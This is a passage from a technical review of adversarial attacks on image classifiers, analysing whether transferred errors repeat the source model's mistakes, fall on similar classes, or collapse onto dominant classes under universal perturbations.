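\text{different mistake} &= P\big[T(x') \notin \{y,\, S(x')\}\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The three ratios add up to 1, and the last two add up to the fooled ratio. The percentages from Liu and colleagues correspond to the same-mistake ratio divided by the fooled ratio, so they leave out images that the target model still classifies correctly.

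Waseda and colleagues used three ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and STL-10, which has larger photographs but only 5,000 training images. On each dataset, they attacked 2,000 images that all the models classified correctly, using untargeted and targeted versions of one-step attacks and ten-step PGD. For the targeted attacks, they chose the intended classes at random. Their L2 limits allow a root mean square change of about 5 levels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on STL-10, well below the 23 in the ImageNet study.

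The researchers changed one thing at a time to vary how similar the models were. For Fashion-MNIST they built four simple networks, and for the other datasets they used two VGG networks, two ResNets and a DenseNet. They trained each architecture three times, twice from the same initial weights and once from different ones. They also used earlier versions of the source model, saved during training, as target models. Two networks with the same architecture and initial weights differed only because of chance in training, such as the order of the images.

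They also measured similarity directly, using a method from Tramèr and colleagues. They moved each of 1,000 images along the source model's gradient, recorded how far it went before each model's prediction changed, and averaged the differences between the two distances. Similarity matters for transfer because, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the boundaries of two models tend to be closer to each other than the image is to either of them. A step that crosses one boundary will therefore often cross the other.

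### Mostly the same mistake

In these ten-class tests, most of the target model's errors repeated the source model's mistake. The fooled ratio and the same-mistake ratio were both higher for models from the same architecture family, and for a source model paired with its earlier versions, than for other pairs. The correlation between the two ratios exceeded 0.99 in all the main results. The same-mistake ratio fell as the distance between the models' decision boundaries grew, with correlations below −0.90. A momentum attack produced the same pattern.

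The correlation of 0.99 is partly expected, because same mistakes are part of the fooled ratio. The correlation would be 1 if same mistakes made up a fixed share of errors for every pair of models, whether that share were 60% or 20%. The high correlation means that target models differ mostly in the number of same mistakes, but the finding that most errors are same mistakes rests on the counts.

Waseda and colleagues report exact counts for one test, a targeted PGD attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with VGG-16 as the target model. They ran it once with ResNet-18 alone as the source model and once with ResNet-18 and a DenseNet together.

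| Outcome | Attack on ResNet-18 | Attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| Only ResNet-18 fooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Different mistakes | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake | 426 | 842 |

When the attack used ResNet-18 alone, 4,586 images fooled that model. VGG-16 still classified 85% of these correctly, repeated ResNet-18's mistake on 9% and made a different mistake on 5%. Same mistakes made up 63% of VGG-16's 676 errors. Adding the DenseNet to the attack produced many more same mistakes and raised their share to 80%, which fits the ImageNet result that ensembles improve targeted transfer. Waseda and colleagues stress that the number of different mistakes fell slightly, but far fewer images now fooled ResNet-18, so different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2% of those images.

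Nearly identical models also made different mistakes. For one-step targeted attacks on STL-10, the different-mistake ratio was around 20% even when the two networks had the same architecture and initial weights. In decision-region plots for a CIFAR-10 bird, even versions of one network saved 20 epochs apart (an epoch is one pass through the training data) made different mistakes in some areas. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to models using non-robust features differently, and support this explanation with a separate training experiment.

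Most of these tests had only ten classes, where choosing at random among the nine wrong classes would produce the same mistake 11% of the time, so the researchers added a 100-class dataset of aircraft photographs. Untargeted attacks again produced many same mistakes. Under targeted attacks from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, same mistakes made up 6.0% to 9.8% of the errors, depending on the attack. The following table compares the three studies by the share of same mistakes among images that fooled both models.

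| Test | Classes | Attack | Same mistakes | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout to softmax | 10 | untargeted | 84.6% | 11% |
| MNIST, maxout to RBF | 10 | untargeted | 54.3% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 to VGG-16 | 10 | targeted PGD | 63% | 11% |
| Aircraft, ResNet-18 to VGG-16 | 100 | targeted PGD | 6.0% | 1% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 to four others | 1,000 | untargeted | 17–23% | 0.1% |

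Whether most errors are same mistakes depends on the number of classes. The CIFAR-10 and aircraft rates are 63% and 6%, but both are about six times chance. The ImageNet rates are further above chance than any others in the table, although most errors there were different mistakes. The studies also differ in their models, attacks and perturbation sizes, so the number of classes may not be the only reason their results differ.

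### The effect of perturbation size

On CIFAR-10, larger perturbations increased the same-mistake ratio, while the different-mistake ratio stayed almost constant or rose. Both ratios are fractions of the images that fooled the source model. Same mistakes can therefore make up a larger share of the target model's errors without different mistakes becoming less common. For example, if a stronger attack raised same mistakes from 10% to 60% of the images that fooled the source model and left different mistakes at 10%, the share would rise from 50% to 86%. Waseda and colleagues conclude that a larger perturbation does not remove the mismatch between the classes it pushes the two models towards.

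Attacks that minimize the change needed to fool the source model hardly transfer. On CIFAR-10, their images did not fool even an earlier version of the source model, from epoch 80 of 100. This left too few errors to measure how often they matched the source model's mistakes.

The trend towards agreement probably has a limit. In the ImageNet plots, models agreed on the first wrong class along the gradient but disagreed further out. The two results are compatible because those plots follow a straight line away from the image, whereas PGD updates its direction at each step. Still, the CIFAR-10 trend can't be extrapolated to much larger perturbations.

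### Could a collapse start in the source model?

The share of same mistakes limits how far the target model's overall spread can move from the source model's. Take the images that fool both models, and let $a$ be the share on which they make the same mistake. For any class $j$, let $q_j^S$ and $q_j^T$ be the shares of these images that the source and target models assign to it. The two shares can differ only because of images on which the models disagree, so

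$$\big|q_j^T - q_j^S\big| \le 1 - a$$

If the source model labels 90% of the images as frogs and $a$ is 63%, the target model must label at least 53% as frogs, so a strong collapse in the source model would carry over to the target. If $a$ is 20%, as in the ImageNet study, the target would label between 10% and 30% of the images as frogs, because the models would disagree on most of the images that the source labels as frogs.

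When the source model's collapse is weaker, the limits on the target model's share of "ostrich" predictions can be wide even if agreement is fairly high. Suppose the source model labels 60% of the images as ostriches, and the models agree on 60% of all images. If the disagreements all fall on the source model's ostriches, the target model predicts "ostrich" for only 20% of the images. If they all fall on the other images, and the target model calls each of those an ostrich, it predicts "ostrich" for every image. The rate at which the models agree on individual images therefore doesn't determine how the target model's predictions are spread across classes.

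The 63% on CIFAR-10 also comes from an attack with randomly chosen intended classes, which spreads the source model's errors roughly evenly across classes. The source model's predictions therefore did not collapse onto a few classes, so this result can't show whether the target model would repeat such a collapse. The untargeted results are more relevant, but Waseda and colleagues do not report how often each class was predicted in them.

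Liu and colleagues list each model's five most common wrong classes on the adversarial images generated with VGG-16. "Jigsaw puzzle" is on all five lists and tops every one except GoogLeNet's. This could mean that the wrong class transfers from VGG-16 to the target models, or that all five models tend to classify strongly perturbed images as jigsaw puzzles.

Simple inheritance from VGG-16 doesn't explain GoogLeNet's most common wrong classes well. The most common is "prayer rug", at 12%, compared with 5% for VGG-16, so at least half of these predictions cannot be copies of VGG-16's. GoogLeNet had the lowest agreement with VGG-16 of the four target models, yet its five most common wrong classes cover 32% of the predictions, almost as many as VGG-16's (34%), while those of the ResNets cover 17% to 21%. This is weak evidence that some of the concentration in a few classes comes from the target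 model itself, because with only 100 images, each percentage point is about one photograph.

A more direct test would look separately at the cases where the target model makes a different mistake from the source model. If "jigsaw puzzle" were as common in those cases as in the ones where both models make the same mistake, inheritance could not be the main cause. Attacking the same target model from several source models would also help, since an inherited collapse should change with the source model.

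### Newer models

It is unclear whether these results hold for vision transformers or for CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adversarial images made on four convolutional networks at once fooled four models with transformer layers between 32% and 68% of the time, compared with over 99% for the source networks. Fewer errors might also mean fewer repeats of the source networks' mistakes, if the link that Waseda and colleagues found extends to these models, but the success rates can't confirm this.

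*Beyond Attack Success Rate* tested transfer among three transformers and among four convolutional networks on medical images. Success rates were 91% to 93% between transformers and 72% to 82% between convolutional networks, and the paper presents this as evidence that transformers have more similar weaknesses. But the models used ImageNet weights without further training on the medical images, so many of the errors may have existed before the attack. The transformers' near-uniform success rates are therefore poor evidence that they make the same mistakes.

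The relationship between model similarity and attack transfer may not be simple. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the internal activations of many convolutional networks. For some attacks, they could predict transfer success from similarity with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

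The count of same and different mistakes would be worth repeating on adversarially trained classifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that these classifiers tend to be sensitive in the same regions of an image, even across architectures, while pairs that include an ordinary classifier have almost no overlap. Plain PGD transferred well between the adversarially trained models, on average about as well as a much more elaborate attack. If shared sensitivity also leads to shared wrong classes, these models should make the same mistake more often than ordinary ones do.

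## Errors that fall on similar classes

On ImageNet, most of a target model's errors differ from the source model's, and many of these are predictions of classes that resemble the true one. Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* for transfers among seven models, using the models' own rankings of the classes and a hierarchy that groups classes by meaning.

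### Transfers among seven models

The seven models were five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Large). The researchers kept the 19,025 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven models classified correctly. They attacked these images with 50-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 38/255 and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no such limit but is designed to keep the L2 norm of the change small.

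This produced 289,244 transferred adversarial examples, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from the Carlini-Wagner attack. That is about 15 for each clean image, because each image counts once for every combination of attack, source model and target model in which it transfers.

Both attacks aimed at an intended class. The paper counts a transfer as untargeted when the source model predicts the intended class and the target model predicts neither that class nor the true one. If all 289,244 examples meet this definition, they are all what Waseda and colleagues call different mistakes, meaning that the two models predict different wrong classes.

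For each adversarial example, the researchers checked where the model had ranked the newly predicted class on the clean image. The true class always ranked first. The new prediction had ranked second or third in 59.6% of cases, and second to fifth in 71.1%. If it were chosen uniformly at random from the 999 wrong classes, it would fall in second to fifth place 0.4% of the time.

The paper's count and percentage for the second figure don't match. The text gives 215,717 examples, which would be 74.6%, but states the percentage as approximately 71%. The separate results for PGD (71.5%) and Carlini-Wagner (70.5%) combine to 71.1%, so the count probably has a wrong digit, and 205,717 would fit.

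Ozbulak and colleagues then grouped the classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and counted how often the wrong class belonged to the same group as the true one. The table shows some of their groups. The "even guess" column gives the rate expected if every wrong class were equally likely.

| True class is a | Classes in group | Error stays in group | Even guess | Error in clean top five |
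|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Device | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 68.7% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |
| Any organism | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% | 72.8% |
| Any artifact | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% | 70.2% |

### Group size and the choice of groups

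Larger groups of classes receive more errors by chance. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a model guessing at random would mistake a dog for another canine about one time in eight. The observed rate of 84.6% is between six and seven times that. The rate for felines is lower, at 51.3%, but it is more than 40 times what random guessing would produce, so chance can't explain the pattern.

Group size also doesn't explain the difference between groups. There are nearly as many device classes as canine classes, but errors on devices stay within the group only a third of the time. The researchers conclude that organisms have much higher within-group rates than artifacts, but this difference appears only in the smaller groups. The rates for the two branches as wholes are almost equal.

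A likely reason is that WordNet groups classes by meaning, while a classifier learns from pixels. Dog breeds are close in both meaning and appearance, but two devices with the same purpose can look nothing alike. The mechanism group is the clearest example. Its errors almost always go to classes outside the group, yet 63.8% of them go to a class that the model had ranked in its top five for the clean image.

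*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) reports results for 800 dog photographs attacked with DeepFool on GoogLeNet. Of the attacks tested, DeepFool caused the least confusion between classes with distant meanings, but it still occasionally led the model to predict a class that was far from the original in meaning and had similar visual patterns.

The top-five rate is therefore the better guide to which classes a model treats as similar. It varies much less between groups, but it still varies between models. For organisms, it ranges from 55.6% for ViT-Base to 86.8% for AlexNet.

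### The large limit and the selected images

Ozbulak and colleagues set the PGD limit at 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255, to obtain many transfers, so their PGD results may not hold for weaker attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced nearly the same results without that limit, which eases this concern. Under that attack, 83.2% of the misclassified canines were classified as other canines, compared with 85.7% under PGD.

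The stopping rule may matter more. The researchers tested each image against the models at every step and stopped the attack once the image became adversarial. This would tend to leave images just outside the true class's region, where the models are most likely to predict a similar class. An attack that runs for a fixed number of steps might move images further, and the models' predictions diverged further out in Liu and colleagues' plots.

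Keeping only images that all seven models classify correctly removes 62% of the validation set. The discarded images include some that a model already confused with a similar class, so the study can't show which classes the models would predict for them under attack.

The totals also give canines extra weight. Canines make up 13% of the clean images but 18% of the transferred examples, because the average canine image transferred 21 times, compared with 12 times for the average bird image. An overall rate that weighted each clean image equally could be somewhat different.

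### Comparison with ordinary errors

The models made no errors on the selected clean images, so the study has no baseline for the kind of error they make without an attack. Other work suggests that ordinary errors also stay among similar classes. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), a ResNet-18 sorted images into ten broad groups with 96.5% accuracy, while accuracy on the 253 finer classes within those groups was 71.2%. If the networks for the two tasks behave alike, most errors on the finer task must be confusions within a group.

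Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, compared classifiers' errors on clean and attacked images. They attacked each classifier directly, using untargeted 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255, so these are not transfer results. On CIFAR-10, divided into animals and vehicles, 84.5% of a normally trained model's errors on clean images stayed within the correct group, compared with 80.0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of five classes, the figures were 33.7% and 36.8%. For two adversarially trained models, the attack changed the share by at most about eight percentage points.

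So the attack barely changes the kind of error, and much of the similarity between true and predicted classes probably comes from confusions that the model already had. Ma and colleagues go further and call an untargeted PGD image "just as ineffective" as a clean one at causing errors between groups. That holds for the share of errors that fall between groups, but not for the share of images. If a model misclassified 5% of clean images and all attacked ones, then with the CIFAR-10 shares above, errors between groups would rise from 0.8% of images to 20%.

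### Plausible confusions or security failures

Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many transferred errors are plausible misclassifications and shouldn't automatically count as successes for the attacker. They reason that the threat from adversarial examples is one of security, and that mistaking one brown dog breed for another is less serious than misreading a road sign and causing an accident. They want evaluations on ImageNet to take the class hierarchy into account.

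Their argument also affects how to interpret success rates. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* notes that researchers generally consider highly transferable attacks more powerful because they seem to exploit fundamental weaknesses rather than the quirks of one model. But if most transfers only move an image to the runner-up class, a high success rate may partly reflect how many near-identical classes ImageNet contains. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that there were still no standard criteria for evaluating transfer attacks, so researchers have no agreed way to discount such errors.

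However, a class that ranks high in a model's predictions may not seem plausible to a person. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowd workers judged a network's predictions on adversarial images, with five people judging each image. The error rate was 92.0% by the official labels and 76.8% when predictions that the workers accepted also counted as correct, so the workers accepted about one error in six. In one example, the network classified a jeep as an ambulance after the perturbation shifted its attention to a red cross. The models and attacks differ from those in the 2021 study, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, but a person clearly wouldn't make every within-group error.

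The main objection is that the harm an error causes depends on how the classifier is used. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) studies attacks that add misleading text to images, and it counts every wrong prediction as a successful attack on the ground that any error could be harmful in a critical application. Its example is one road sign recognised as another. Both signs would belong to the same group in a hierarchy of objects, so a measure that excused errors within a group would excuse this one.

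Two research teams accept that some errors are more serious than others, and both allow classes to be grouped accordingly. Ma and colleagues consider it far more dangerous for a self-driving car to mistake a pedestrian for a car than a car for a bus, and note that users can define groups to capture the errors that matter to them. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) contrast a Persian cat mistaken for a Siamese with a cat mistaken for a 120 km/h minimum speed sign, and they also allow for groups based on danger.

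Both teams then showed that an attacker can deliberately cause the worse errors. One method from Kumano and colleagues runs a targeted attack on the highest-scoring class outside the true group, and tries the next-highest if that fails. On normally trained models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the first attempt caused every image to be classified outside its group. The tendency towards similar classes therefore does not protect against an attacker who has access to the model. These experiments did not test whether a transfer attacker could do the same.

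Kumano and colleagues also claim that standard attacks typically stay within a group, but their figures don't support this. The share of images that the model placed in the right group fell from 87.5% to 26.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 81.7% to 12.2% on ImageNet, so most images left their group. Their ImageNet groups contained fewer than two classes on average. In the transfer study, where all 410 organisms could form one group, 90% of errors stayed within the group. The within-group rate depends heavily on how broadly similarity is defined, so it is hard to interpret without the group sizes.

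The ordinary success rate still seems a reasonable measure of whether an attack worked, since the perturbation did change a correct answer. It also seems reasonable to count the errors that would do damage in a given use. That count should group classes by what matters in that use rather than by WordNet. For example, confusing two breeds of dog could be acceptable in a wildlife survey but not in a kennel's identification system.

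### Cats and dogs

Attacks made directly on the classifier show the same tendency for individual classes on smaller datasets. The results below all come from such attacks, so they are evidence about transfer only if the target model confuses the same classes.

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with untargeted 20-step PGD. The classifier labeled almost half of the dogs as cats and over 40% of the cats as dogs. If its predictions had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would have received about 11%.

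They trace this to the gradient of the loss. A network turns an image into a final internal representation $z$ and computes the logit of each class $j$ as the product of $z$ with a weight vector $w_j$. For an image of class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\nabla_z\big(-\log p_y\big) = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(w_j - w_y)$$

The attack moves the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability. In the earlier example of a cat photograph with 12% for dog and just under 2% for frog, the dog direction gets about seven times the weight of the frog direction. As the image moves towards "dog", the probability of dog usually rises, which increases that weight. Hou and colleagues use a version of the formula that assumes a model classifies clean images perfectly and omits the $w_y$ term, but the weights $p_j$ are the same. They conclude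 that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at the most similar classes, which they call hard-class pairs.

Giving these pairs more weight during adversarial training reduced the share of dogs labeled as cats to 30.6%. The new model also resisted the attack more often, so the drop doesn't show that its remaining errors were less concentrated. The researchers also tested transfer, using images made on a ResNet-101, but reported only accuracy for that test.

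This mechanism can't fully explain the ImageNet results, because those attacks aimed at an intended class and did not follow the gradient of the untargeted loss. The target model's decision boundaries are a more likely cause. A perturbation that fails to reach the intended class on the target model can still push the image across the nearest boundary, usually into a similar class.

### Ten digits

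The appendix of *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* has a complete table of the wrong labels predicted on MNIST under an untargeted 40-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Each row below shows the percentage of one digit's misclassified images that received each wrong label. The last row is the unweighted average of the ten rows.

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
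|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.4 | 22.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20.7 | 39.3 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.0 | – | 14.7 | 0.9 | 23.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 33.0 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 21.8 | – | 25.0 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 26.0 | 11.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 4.3 | – | 0.0 | 77.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 8.1 | – | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 53.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 38.6 | 0.3 | – | 11.5 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 39.1 |
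| 6 | 13.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 65.8 | – | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | – | 1.4 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 15.0 | 38.0 | 1.3 | 24.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | – | 16.8 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | – |
| Average | 2.2 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 9.5 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 14.5 |

Classifiers mostly label threes as fives. They also label sixes as fives and often mistake fours and nines for each other. According to the paper, this may be because a perturbation can more easily turn a digit into one that reuses its strokes. For instance, a seven with curved lines looks similar to a three.

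Classifiers often confuse similar digits mainly in one direction. Two thirds of the misclassified sixes become fives, but only 11.5% of the fives become sixes. Similarity is therefore not symmetrical for a classifier, and some digits gain far more misclassified images than they lose to any one similar digit.

### Why the overall spread can stay almost flat

The rows of the MNIST table are much more concentrated than their average. The rows have a mean entropy of 2.08 bits, or about 4.2 effective classes, while the average row has an entropy of 3.12 bits, or 8.7 effective classes out of ten. For 3s, 77% of errors are predictions of 5, but 5 accounts for only 20% of all errors because most other digits are most often misclassified as something other than 5.

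A class receives a large share of all predictions only if the classifier assigns it images from many true classes. If each true class is most often mistaken for a different class, as in the earlier example of pairs of classes mistaken for each other, predictions overall stay evenly spread across classes.

Errors that stay within a group of similar classes also leave the group's total number of predictions unchanged. Suppose an attack on a balanced ImageNet test set made a classifier label every canine as the same breed and spread all other predictions evenly over the classes in the other groups. That breed would receive 13% of the predictions, but the predictions overall would still cover about 530 effective classes.

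Even when errors fall on similar classes, they can still concentrate on a few classes overall. If "cat" were the closest class to dogs, deer, frogs, horses and birds, errors from all five would concentrate on "cat". This happens to a lesser degree with the digit 5 on MNIST. The overall spread therefore depends on how many classes have the same closest class, which the within-group rates from ImageNet don't show.

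Of the 147,621 transferred examples made from images of organisms, 132,865 were classified as a different organism. Any single label outside the organism branch, such as the "jigsaw puzzle" label that was common in the tests by Liu and colleagues, can therefore account for at most 10% of the errors on organisms. This limit doesn't apply to labels within the branch.

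## Collapse of predictions onto a few classes

The clearest examples of collapse come from universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one pattern that an attacker adds to every image, instead of computing a separate perturbation for each, and it changes the model's prediction on most of them. Researchers have mostly counted the predicted classes on the same model they used to compute the pattern, so their figures are only indirect evidence about transfer.

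### How the algorithm builds one pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad P\big[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition keeps the pattern small. The second requires the pattern to change the model's prediction on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all images. The fraction of images whose prediction actually changes is the pattern's fooling ratio. This ratio ignores the true class, so an image that the model already got wrong also counts if its predicted class changes.

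The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the prediction for image $x_i$, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra change that would do so:

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x_i + v + r) \neq f(x_i)$$

Finding the exact minimum is hard, so the researchers approximate it with DeepFool, a method that treats the decision boundaries near an image as flat and steps towards the closest one. The algorithm then adds the extra change to the pattern and projects the sum back into the permitted region, $v \leftarrow \Pi(v + \Delta v_i)$. After each pass through the images, it measures the fooling ratio on the whole set and stops if the ratio is high enough. Each step moves towards the boundary closest to one image, so the procedure does not favour any class.

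The researchers computed the patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, with an L-infinity limit of 10 levels out of 255. On the 50,000 validation images, the patterns changed 78% to 94% of predictions, depending on the network. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, half the number of classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions.

On CaffeNet, a universal pattern with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 85% of predictions, while random vectors of the same norm changed only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the decision boundaries. They computed the smallest adversarial change for each validation image and found that the directions of these changes lie mostly in a small subspace. A random vector from the 100 leading directions of this subspace changed nearly 38% of predictions on new images. The shared directions help explain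 why one pattern works on so many images, but they don't explain why those images end up in the same class.

### Labels that nobody chose

The researchers drew a graph to see which classes GoogLeNet assigned to the altered images. Each node is a class, and an arrow runs from class $i$ to class $j$ if the pattern makes GoogLeNet label most images of class $i$ as class $j$. The graph falls into separate pieces, and in each piece nearly all the arrows point to a single class. The researchers call these classes dominant labels and stress that the algorithm found them without being instructed to.

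The graph is striking because so many arrows lead to the same class. The separate pieces are expected, since each class has at most one outgoing arrow, and any such graph breaks up into pieces that each lead to one class or to a loop. An attack that swaps classes in pairs would also produce separate pieces, with two classes in each. The graph doesn't show how large the collapse is, because an arrow looks the same whether it represents 51% or 100% of a class's images.

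Radji (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment on a small scale as a student research project. The model was a VGG-11 trained on ImageNet, with a new final layer for the 20 classes of the VOC2012 dataset. A pattern computed from 1,000 images reached a fooling ratio of 56%, short of the intended 80%. Some labels were again dominant. Classes of the same category, such as cats and dogs, were also strongly linked, so a universal pattern does not remove the tendency towards similar classes. Radji shows the labels in a graph but does not give their shares. VOC2012 photographs can show several labelled objects, and the test used only one label for each photograph, so some of the new predictions may name something that is in the picture.

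### How strong the collapse is

Ye and colleagues measured the shares for their own attack, FG-UAP. It works on the features $h(x)$ that a network computes just before the logits, and looks for a pattern that makes the features of the perturbed image point in a different direction from those of the clean one. The loss to be minimized is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{h(x)\cdot h(x+v)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(x+v)\|}$$

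This loss contains no class labels. The table shows results on nine ImageNet models for patterns with a limit of 10/255, each computed on the model it attacks. The three DeiT models are vision transformers. $D_k$ is again the dominance ratio for the $k$ most common classes.

| Model | Fooling ratio | $D_1$ | $D_3$ | $D_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
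| VGG-16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 92.5% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-Small | 83.5% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-Base | 85.6% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

The predictions of all nine models collapse strongly, but in different ways. AlexNet and VGG-19 have the same fooling ratio, but VGG-19 assigns 93% of the images to one class and AlexNet only 35%. ResNet-50 divides most of its predictions among a few classes. Spreading all predictions outside the top five as evenly as possible gives upper bounds on the effective number of classes of 1.8 for VGG-16, 7.3 for ResNet-50 and 62 for AlexNet.

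Ye and colleagues computed the patterns on the same 50,000 images they used for testing, which could make the attack look stronger than it is. But when they computed them on only 1,000 of those images, the fooling ratios of the six convolutional networks fell by less than one percentage point.

Not every universal attack causes this collapse. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) compared several methods on VGG-19 with the same limit of 10 levels. Two of the methods in the table, GAP and NAG, train a second network to generate the patterns.

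| Method | Fooling ratio | $D_1$ | $D_3$ | $D_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm (2016) | 77.8% | 15.7% | 30.8% | 35.0% |
| GAP | 80.1% | 8.1% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| NAG | 83.8% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Dominant patterns | 97.5% | 92.9% | 95.1% | 95.5% |

With the original algorithm, the most common class receives less than a sixth of the predictions. NAG fools the model more often, but the model's predictions still hardly collapse onto a few classes. This may be because NAG is built to produce many different patterns, which need not all push predictions towards the same class.

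The method in the last row optimizes for something close to a collapse. It searches for a pattern that, when added to any image, makes the model give the same output as it gives for the pattern alone, but it doesn't specify the class. The result depends on how the method measures similarity between outputs. With cosine similarity, the model assigned 92.9% of the images to the pattern's class, compared with 30.4% for Euclidean distance and 9.2% for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions.

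Whether a class counts as dominant depends on the threshold. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) call a class dominant if the model wrongly assigns at least a third of all inputs to it. By that rule, all nine FG-UAP patterns have a dominant class, though AlexNet's barely meets the threshold, but the original algorithm's pattern for VGG-19 has none. Under their second definition, a class is dominant if it receives at least a third of the inputs from each of at least a third of the other classes. This definition is closer to the graph for GoogLeNet, which also counts classes instead of images.

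### The class of the pattern alone

Ye and colleagues also gave each of the nine models the pattern alone as an input image. Each model assigned it to the class that it predicted for most of the perturbed images. For GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, that class was "brain coral". The pattern therefore seems to act as a faint picture of one class, and the model responds to this picture more strongly than to the photograph.

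A linear classifier would behave in the same way. If its logits are $z(x) = Wx + b$, then adding the pattern gives

$$z(x+v) = z(x) + Wv$$

The term $Wv$ is the same for every image. If it adds 12 to the logit for "brain coral" and nothing to the others, the classifier will label as "brain coral" every image whose "brain coral" logit was less than 12 below the highest logit. When the input is the pattern alone, the logits are $Wv + b$, and the top class is also "brain coral" if $Wv$ is large compared with $b$.

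Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) found something similar on VGG-16 in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, even though deep networks are not linear. Their attack is like FG-UAP but compares logits instead of features, and it made the model label 90.1% of the perturbed images "brain coral". The classes with the highest logits for the pattern alone were almost exactly those with the highest average logits over the perturbed images. The network's response to a perturbed image was closer to its response to the clean image in the first few layers, but much closer to its response to the pattern in the deep layers.

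Two other studies support this account. *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) reports that the model's output for perturbed images correlates strongly with its output for the universal pattern but only weakly with its output for the original image. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that universal patterns designed to produce a chosen class sharply reduce the entropy inside the network, and interprets this as a sign that the pattern's features determine the prediction at an early layer.

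Out of 50,000 images, 1,282 kept their original prediction under one of the patterns that Zhang and colleagues computed for VGG-16, and 1,307 did so under another; 1,028 images were in both groups. They tended to contain strong edges or repetitive content, which suggests that an image can outweigh the pattern if the model responds strongly enough to the image.

### Do the dominant labels fill large regions?

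Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesized, without testing it, that dominant labels "occupy large regions in the image space" and are therefore good labels for a perturbation to push most images toward.

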